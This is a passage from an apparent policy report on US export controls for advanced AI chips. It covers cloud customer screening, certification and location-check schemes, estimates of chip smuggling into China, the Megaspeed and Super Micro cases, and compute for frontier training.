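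The outcome therefore depends on what the hyperscaler demands of its resellers. Under the 2025 guidance, it is a warning sign if a cloud provider that buys chips can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A hyperscaler could apply the same standard to its resellers and require the end customer's name for any order above the threshold. If the reseller then passes on a convincing lie, the laboratory still trains its model, and the hyperscaler has probably broken no rule.

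But at the same price, the 230,000 chips for a frontier run would cost $18.4 billion, and no company would take an order that large from a stranger. Even if the law required nothing, the hyperscaler's lenders would want to know who would be paying for the next five years, and its engineers would spend months planning the cluster with the customer's engineers. A shell company couldn't get through that process. A large, genuine company acting for a Chinese developer might, but there are few companies of that size, and most have a lot to lose.

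A developer can avoid this scrutiny by splitting the work into small orders that each look ordinary. The 2025 report on verification mechanisms recommends assuming that a cloud's seemingly separate customers may all be working for one actor who has divided a job among them. This is a serious weakness in monitoring fine-tuning and experiments, which a developer can run in separate pieces, but it matters much less for a frontier training run because the chips have to work together on a fast network.

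### Objections to more checking

Cloud customers include banks, hospitals and governments, which may not want a provider to study how they use the machines they rent. Counting chips and metering electricity should not bother them much, since providers need those figures to run the data center. Analyzing the meter readings to infer what a customer is doing is more intrusive, even if nobody opens the customer's files. A provider could limit the analysis to very large clusters and disclose it in the contract.

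Companies that commented on the 2021 plan wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2024 that those laws either did not protect the personal data involved or exempted it. European regulators might have disagreed, particularly about records of individual users.

Businesses also objected to the cost and breadth of the 2024 proposal. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* pointed out that its definition of cloud infrastructure included services such as content delivery networks and domain name resolution, which have nothing to do with training AI. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, complained that the scope lacked coherence and that the proposal was too unclear about what an adequate program would contain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that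 good cybersecurity practices would deter abuse better than identity checks. Some earlier commenters thought skilled hackers would get around the checks.

Most of this criticism is persuasive against a rule for catching hackers, who need one cheap server for a week and can rent it with a stolen identity. It is less persuasive against a rule for the few customers who rent thousands of advanced chips. The Chamber itself recommended separating the hacking rules from the AI rules. Tan similarly suggests strict checks on companies tied to the Entity List and an audit once any renter exceeds a certain amount of computing power.

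Providers also fear losing customers to foreign competitors. That was a fair objection to the 2024 proposal, which applied only to American companies and their resellers. The objection is weaker now that foreign data centers with American chips also need licenses to serve large Chinese customers.

A more troubling objection is that cloud companies would do most of the checking and have a financial reason not to look closely. BIS has too few staff to examine every customer, and Tan cites the Government Accountability Office's finding that enforcing the hardware controls alone already stretches the agency. A cloud company that looks hard enough may find a reason to give up a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Banks have the same conflict of interest, and regulators deal with it by inspecting their records and fining them. BIS can threaten a hyperscaler's supply of chips abroad,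 but it has no comparable program for inspecting what cloud companies know about their customers.

### What would settle the point

BIS could remove much of the doubt about resellers by saying, in a revised rule or guidance, whether a hyperscaler must learn the end customer's name.

The license applications due before the 17 February deadline would be the first real evidence of how well operators know their customers. If operators apply on behalf of Chinese companies that nobody had publicly linked to them, their checks are finding something. If the applications cover only well-known contracts, either there is little else to find or the operators haven't looked. BIS could find out which by auditing a few large clusters to see who uses them.

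Answering the technical question requires a trial in working data centers. A hyperscaler could meter a few dozen large clusters whose owners have agreed to say what they are running, including some that train recommenders and some that train language models. If those two uses look the same in the metering data, providers will need other evidence to enforce the exemption.

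## Certificates, audits and location checks

Customer screening leaves BIS dependent on what cloud companies find out and do about it. BIS and Congress have also sought proof, before chips ship or at set times afterwards, that forbidden users won't have them. The proof can be a certificate, a report, an inspection or a signal from the chip. Most of it concerns what a chip is or where it is. Only one scheme gives officials a regular, inspectable record of who rents the chips, and none of the schemes covers a data center in the United States.

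The penalties for lying to BIS are much the same in every scheme. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar the company from exporting. An American exporter has good reason to take these penalties seriously, but a data center operator in Shenzhen that lied to the exporter would risk little more than losing its next shipment.

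### Advance approval for trusted data centers

In October 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. The program gives a company standing approval to receive controlled goods, so its suppliers don't need a license for every shipment. The older version covered companies in China and India, but the data center version excluded China and the rest of Country Group D:5. It was for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where advanced chips need a license but BIS is often willing to grant one.

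The data center's operator applies to a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. The rule, printed in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), requires the application to include:

- a list of current and potential customers
- any business ties to organizations on the Entity List and similar lists
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access
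- an account of how much computing power each use will need

The operator's government has to assure Washington that the chips will be used safely and securely. The operator must also agree to on-site reviews by American officials, who look for misuse of computing power as well as missing chips. The approval letter can forbid the operator to supply computing power above a set level to companies or countries of concern. § 744.24 imposed a similar restriction two years later.

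After approval, the operator reports to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, their uses and its current customers. Before the first shipment, it has to certify the chips' end use to the exporter, who keeps the certificate on file.

This is the best design of the group, because BIS gets customers' names and can send someone to check them. But the operator writes the customer list and may know only a reseller's name. The list is also due only every six months, so a customer could rent a cluster in January, finish a training run in April and be gone before the operator lists its current customers in July. Only an inspection of past records would reveal that run.

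An operator that breaks the conditions can lose its status and face the usual penalties. BIS does withdraw the status. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that it removed three companies from the wider program in December 2024. Like the threat to existing rentals under § 744.24, the risk of losing status matters most to operators that are still expanding.

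It is unclear whether any data center ever won approval. The program had run for only about three months when the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two new versions, and talks between governments take time. BIS has now removed most of that rule, according to Morrison Foerster. This may have brought the 2024 version of the program back into force, or that version may have been removed too. BIS lists approved companies in a supplement to the EAR, so any future approval should be easy to spot.

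### Certificates for H200s bound for China

The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips relies on the exporter's certificates. An exporter who leaves them out faces a presumption of denial. The Federal Register (2026) sets out nine requirements, and several of them protect American buyers. The exporter has to show, for example, that sales to China won't delay any American order. These are the ones that concern users:

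- No military or intelligence user, weapons program or company on the Entity List will use the chips, in person or remotely.
- The Chinese buyer has know-your-customer procedures, which the exporter must describe to BIS.
- The exporter gives BIS a list of intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China or in seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone whom the license application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

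Read literally, the last condition bars a developer from publishing a model it trained on rented H200s unless it gets permission first, because a license application can't name everyone who might download the model. This is surprisingly strict, since many of China's leading developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download.

Almost all of this evidence about users comes from the buyer. The exporter collects it and could lose a sale by checking it too closely. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but American officials can't inspect a data center in Shenzhen without Beijing's cooperation. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 extra applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one closely.

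The evidence about the chips is much better. Before every shipment, an independent laboratory must test a representative sample and certify that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. This should stop an exporter from shipping a stronger chip under the H200's name, but testing before shipment can't show who will use the chips once they are in China.

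The certificates aren't meant to keep Chinese companies from training AI. A large Chinese developer with no military ties could appear on the list of remote customers and, if BIS granted the license, train on the chips lawfully. The policy covers only chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. If the same developer wanted H200s for its Singapore subsidiary, the application would still face a presumption of denial.

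### Reports instead of licenses in five countries

American companies are exempt from the license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries only if they meet what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "certain reporting requirements". The company that ships the chips files the reports. That company could be Nvidia, a server maker or a hyperscaler moving its own equipment.

The exemption depends on the reports, so a company that fails to file them may have made an unlicensed shipment. The exemption is still far easier for a hyperscaler to use than the Validated End User program, because nobody has to approve the shipment beforehand and no foreign government has to vouch for it.

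Even monthly shipment reports would be a poor way to monitor chip rentals. A hyperscaler might install 10,000 chips in Malaysia in March for European customers, then rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese company in June. The rental would need a license under § 744.24, but no chips would have moved, and the company that shipped them might never hear about it. BIS could close this gap by also having the hyperscaler list its largest customers, as the Validated End User program does.

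### How timing shows where a chip is

Inspectors can count chips in a data center, but they can't visit every site. Location verification lets a distant computer check a chip's location over the internet, and it relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
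3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature keeps a different machine closer to the server from answering in the chip's place. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

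If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. These figures use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The real maximum distance is shorter, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 kilometers per millisecond and the chip needs time to sign. But a cautious inspector would use the higher speed, in case someone has found a faster route than fiber.

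Slow replies prove much less. A busy network can make a chip look farther away than it is, though never closer. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds gives a limit of 3,000 kilometers, which includes Shenzhen, but the chip might be just across the strait in Malaysia on a bad connection. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but it also has to be fairly close to the chip. For a data center in Hanoi, a limit of 600 kilometers would include the Chinese city of Nanning, so the server would need a reply in about 2 milliseconds to rule Nanning out.

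A smuggler could defeat the method by extracting the secret key and loading it onto a computer in Singapore, which would then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The method's reliability therefore depends on how well the hardware protects the key. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. A missing response would then have to count as a warning sign, although some honest operators keep their machines offline for security.

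### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the House defense bill, would require some check of this kind. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. Senator Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the defense package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI relayed a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support.

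The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer abroad. The Secretary could require timed signals or only periodic audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. If the Secretary chose attestations, the act would only require companies to sign one more statement.

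Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An operator who knows the date can move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. The Secretary could fix this without new legislation by choosing random dates.

If the act becomes law this month with the committee's deadline, the requirement may not start until December 2027, just before the cutoff if "by 2028" means by the start of that year. It would also apply to chips only when they are shipped or transferred, so chips already installed abroad might not be subject to it for years.

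The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's own conduct supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced monitoring software that data center operators could choose to install, and it now has the verification tool that Huang described to senators. Huang says some customers won't accept that tool. They are presumably the ones BIS would most like to check, which is the main argument for a legal requirement.

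### Why location doesn't identify the user

Users in China worked remotely on 2,300 chips in Indonesia for INF Tech and 15,000 in Japan for Tencent. These chips would have passed every location check, because they had not been smuggled and were in the buildings where their owners said they were.

The signature in a location check identifies the chip, and the timing limits its distance from the server. Neither depends on who uploaded the program that the chip is running. If an engineer in Beijing and one in Kuala Lumpur rented the same chip on the same afternoon, its replies to the server would be identical. The committee's version of the act has the same limit, since it requires the mechanism to reveal whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and renting a chip doesn't move it.

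Location checks could even increase demand for rented chips, because developers who can no longer get smuggled ones have more reason to rent.

Location checks would still help a little with the cloud rules. BIS can't audit a data center's customers if it doesn't know that the data center has the chips. With a reliable map of where large numbers of chips are, inspectors would know which data centers to visit, but they would then have to check the customer records.

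### Which schemes reach the hyperscalers

| Scheme | Who vouches to whom | What it reveals about renters | American hyperscalers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated End User program | Data center operator to BIS and other agencies | Customers and uses, every six months | At sites in countries where chips need a license, if the program survives |
| H200 certificates | Exporter to BIS, largely on the Chinese buyer's word | Intended customers when the exporter applies | Hardly at all, since the chips go to China |
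| Five-country reports | Company shipping the chips to BIS | Probably little | Yes, since only American companies qualify |
| Location checks | Chip to a trusted server | Nothing | At sites abroad, under the committee's text |

Location checks are easiest for hyperscalers, which keep their chips in their own buildings, don't want to lose them, and could pass a timed test now. The test is much more useful against a small reseller in Malaysia that might move its servers elsewhere. For blocking frontier training, a hyperscaler's customer list matters more than the location of its chips, but the status of the only scheme built around regular customer lists and inspections is in doubt. The five-country exemption gives hyperscalers the easiest route to new chips in Southeast Asia, apparently without requiring customer lists in return.

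All four schemes begin with a shipment abroad or a transfer within a foreign country, so a hyperscaler that rents ByteDance 60,000 chips in Virginia doesn't have to certify anything under them. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the authority to change this, for example by requiring the same six-monthly customer list for large clusters in the United States. However, IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow and recommends widening it.

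### Evidence that certification works

A year of clean certificates would not be good evidence of compliance, because companies that lie without being caught file the same certificates as honest ones. BIS would have to compare some certificates with records that the certifying company didn't choose, such as bank payments, login records and power readings.

BIS could audit a random sample of the certified clusters instead of checking them all. Suppose it picked 30 large clusters at random from those that operators abroad had certified as having no Chinese users. If one in ten had a hidden Chinese user, and the auditors could recognize one, they would miss every case only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Thirty clean audits would therefore be fairly strong evidence that hidden users were rare. If the auditors found several, BIS would learn which misleading documents the operators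 had accepted. In either case, BIS would have to publish the number of audits and the results, since outsiders couldn't otherwise tell whether it had found no hidden users or done no audits.

The H200 policy may provide a simpler test. If a Chinese developer publishes a model and says it was trained on H200s rented in China under the new licenses, the evidence would be public. BIS would then have to show that it had permitted the training, or act against the companies that had promised it wouldn't happen.

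## Smuggling and renting from foreign data centers

If every American hyperscaler turned Chinese developers away, the developers could still rent from foreign cloud companies or run smuggled chips in China. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington closed off smuggling and remote access and also stopped licensing H200 sales to China, computing power in the United States in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies can use, instead of six times. That means Chinese companies would lose about half of their computing power.

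How much each route supplies is far less certain. Smugglers hide their shipments, and cloud companies rarely name their customers.

### Renting and buying abroad

The Center for Technology and Statecraft's December report lists six ways China can get AI computing power. Rogelberg, who interviewed one of the authors, describes lawful imports of weaker chips, smuggling, renting abroad, and renting in the United States, and says the last is the smallest.

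By the center's figures, about 87 percent of China's remote access to American chips is through data centers outside the United States. If ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells made up the other 13 percent, Chinese companies would be renting about 400,000 chips outside the United States (60,000 × 87 ÷ 13). This is a crude estimate, and the center's range for ByteDance is so wide that the number could be anywhere from 67,000 to 1.3 million.

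Researchers usually convert such figures into H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3, so 400,000 of them would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this unit, like TPP, does not account for memory or software.

Some of the overseas chips that Chinese companies use belong to American cloud companies. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle is in Southeast Asia. A block on American clouds would also cut off this share of the overseas total, but the public estimates don't show how large it is.

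Chinese companies may also own chips abroad. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials worried in June that firms such as Alibaba had bought Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries after the May 2025 changes to the export rules. BIS maintains that such purchases always needed a license. These chips are easy to miss, because counts of smuggled chips exclude them if they stay in Malaysia, and they aren't counted as rentals because the user owns them.

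### How researchers estimate smuggling

The most detailed public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents left lawful channels or went missing. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90 percent of these.

Epoch AI's researchers then adjusted for allegations that might be false, for chips that never reached China, and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form:

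smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found, matters most. Suppose 150,000 of the 282,000 really reached China. The true total is then about 190,000 if they have found 80 percent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they have found 25 percent (Epoch AI's median guess), and 1.5 million if they have found only 10 percent. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

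The second method starts with dealers in China, where selling restricted American chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. Much of this trade is in small lots. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

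Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about a third of China's computing power. The estimate combines two methods, with a median of 530,000 for the first and 700,000 for the second.

Two older estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI gives the central figure of the CNAS estimate as 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

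This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for that year from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates would be off in the same direction. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

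### What the trade statistics add

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, gives a larger figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be 1.5 million chips at one kilowatt each, or 750,000 if the figure includes cooling and other equipment and works out at two kilowatts per chip. Even 750,000 Blackwells would equal about 1.7 million H100s, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. But Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published its figure eleven months later.

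Most of SemiAnalysis's data is available only to subscribers, but the firm has published a comparison of customs records. When a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Ordinary servers, which are not on the US control list, explain some of this gap. Nanos and colleagues think AI servers explain much of the rest, because the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy about 350,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case.

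The high price is good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips, but it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them, since lawful H200 imports could account for some. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips reexported from the United States. If they are right, the new license requirement for Southeast Asia doesn't cover that source.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Amount |
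|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Chips smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
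| King | Chips that Chinese companies could be renting worldwide | To May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents |

The smuggling and renting rows cover different chips, so they can be added. But the top of King's range is only an upper limit.

### Individual purchases and shipments

C4ADS's September 2026 study looks at actual transactions. Kondi used a different kind of record for each of three pathways:

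- **Universities and research institutes.** Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 show purchases of at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The sellers were companies without credentials, and the chips were part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.
- **Shipments through third countries.** Trade data from 2023 to 2025 show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
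- **Hidden ownership.** Company records show a web of owners behind Megaspeed, the importer with $4.6 billion of business. Some of the owners may have ties to China.

The purchases and shipments come to about $15 million, or a third of 1 percent of Megaspeed's imports. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server in the Super Micro case. These records are therefore of little use for estimating how many restricted chips reach China, though they are strong evidence that some do. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total because she counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

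The $4.6 billion figure has the opposite problem. It covers everything Megaspeed imported, including chips that may never have left its data centers.

C4ADS also helped The New York Times investigate the trade. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. Neither Vietnam nor India is among the five countries that BIS singled out in November, although older license requirements may apply there.

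### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, and Nvidia still listed it as an official cloud partner in late November, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating whether it helped Chinese customers get restricted chips.

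"Helped" could mean either renting out chips or smuggling them. Before November 2026, a Singapore company could generally rent chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers without a license, but sending the same chips to China without a license was smuggling.

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling largely because Nvidia found fewer chips at its sites than it had imported. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia's inspection found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion and thinks most were Blackwells. They may be in China, but they could also have been in storage or on their way to another site. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

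Rogelberg reports that Megaspeed is suspected of "funneling" at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Another year of imports might explain why this figure is higher than $4.6 billion. Neither figure is a finding by a court or BIS that Megaspeed diverted that much.

The Commerce Department's handling of the case is also disputed. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department then reportedly delayed an Entity List designation for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for one. If the reports are accurate, the timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the pause.

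*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced its decision to add Megaspeed to the Entity List.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations now needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

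The listing stops Megaspeed from getting new chips, but the company still has tens of thousands of old ones. If it was renting a large number of them to Chinese customers before 19 November, it needs a license by 17 February to continue. BIS's stated penalty for continuing without one is the loss of future supplies. Megaspeed has already lost those, so the criminal investigation is probably a stronger deterrent.

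### Super Micro

Prosecutors have got further in a case involving Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. They allege that a group including Super Micro employees sold $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them to China through brokers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The front company does not seem to be Megaspeed, so adding the two cases together probably doesn't double-count chips.

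The group allegedly prepared for inspections. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, surveillance footage is said to show a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, and an associate using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers. The stickers could have fooled an inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list. A timed location check of the kind Congress is considering would have exposed the dummies, because they had no chips that could sign the reply.

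Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might bear on the defense.

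In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping forge documents to hide illegal exports. They reportedly include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays the report from Ars Technica.

| Case | Established | Alleged or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It imported billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. BIS has put it on the Entity List, and the Justice Department is investigating. | Chips missing from its sites went to China. Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia made contact. |
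| Super Micro | Sun has admitted conspiring to export servers illegally. | Liaw took part. Most of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. |

### Renting from foreign providers

Renting gave Chinese developers the same chips with much less legal risk than smuggling. INF Tech, for example, rented from an Indonesian company that had 32 of Nvidia's GB200 server racks, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 2,300 chips.

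Renting in Southeast Asia seems to have grown when the US tightened its rules on chip sales. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance have steadily shifted training abroad since then. They lease chips from non-Chinese operators.

Smuggling also appears to have flourished. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. The restriction may therefore have pushed buyers toward both renting and smuggling. Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips now have a similar reason to look for smuggled ones.

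A Chinese company that rents servers abroad doesn't have to upload its data from China. Wccftech, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that engineers carried hard drives with more than 80 terabytes of training data to rented servers in Malaysia. A provider that tried to identify Chinese customers by watching for large uploads from China would have missed them.

Renters have also looked beyond Southeast Asia. Tencent's large contract is in Japan. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The report on Moonshot (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*) came out on 6 November, almost two weeks before the new rule took effect.

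### What has changed since November

The rule has been in force for only about three weeks, and the early evidence comes mostly from suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order, and banks have paused loans for related projects. If this is accurate, the rule is already slowing the growth of the region's rental market.

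Data center operators with Chinese tenants are also reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. This could help Washington if the chips go to other lawful users. But Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so an operator in a hurry may get its best offer from a smuggler's front company.

Moving to another country helps smugglers more than renters. The license requirement for Chinese customers applies in Europe and Japan as well as in Malaysia, so a European provider would now need a license for a large rental to Moonshot. Moonshot could avoid that only by renting fewer chips, hiding its identity, or renting in the United States. But a smuggler who orders servers for a fake customer in Japan avoids the license requirement that now applies in Malaysia.

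This is why Pilz predicts that smuggling will shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. There is little public evidence of this so far, which is unsurprising because customs statistics take time to appear and court cases take much longer.

Other recent reports suggest that restricted chips are still available in China. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that in October an Israeli security firm, Lava, detected 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that several Chinese companies offer to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and that at least one claims to get them from Malaysia. These offers don't prove that the companies have any chips.

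Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers identified "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces can show which chip a developer used but not where the chip was, and using a Blackwell in Indonesia was lawful at the time.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese hyperscalers to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg. The firm published that forecast in December, after the rule took effect. The forecast is hard to reconcile with strict enforcement unless BIS grants many licenses or the new sites mainly run exempt recommender systems.

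### What would settle the size of the leak

Cloud companies' records already show how many chips Chinese developers rent, at least where the companies know their customers. A reporting requirement would replace a wide range of estimates with a count, as it would for rentals in the United States. If the reports also named the provider, they would show how much of the renting abroad is from American hyperscalers and how much is from foreign companies that Chinese developers could use instead.

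Smuggling is harder to measure because the share that goes undetected is the least certain number. More indictments would add known cases but wouldn't reveal that share, while random inspections could. Suppose BIS picked 500 servers at random from those shipped to Southeast Asia since 2024 and asked to see each one running. If the owners couldn't produce 50 of them, about 10 percent of the servers shipped in that period would be missing, give or take 3 points. Inspectors would have to test the chips as well as read the serial numbers, and they would still need to find out where the missing servers went.

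Random inspections in Southeast Asia would miss chips that travel through the United States, Vietnam or India. Customs agencies could look for those chips by comparing individual shipments instead of national totals, using serial numbers where they have them. Beijing is unlikely to help, but Taiwan and the countries along the way could match their records to see which servers arrived and then left again.

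Liaw's trial may provide a firmer figure for one large case. If prosecutors can trace the servers from the front company to buyers in China, the evidence should show how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached them. Epoch AI could then use that figure in place of one of the largest assumptions in its model.

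## Whether the available computing power is enough for frontier training

If the Center for Technology and Statecraft is right, ByteDance will be renting about 60,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026. In 100 days, those chips together could perform about half as many calculations as the largest known training run took, which is short of frontier scale. But some of the best models of 2026 took far less computing power than that run, and about 13,000 of the same chips would be enough to train one.

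### The largest runs so far

Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data takes this figure from Epoch AI's database.

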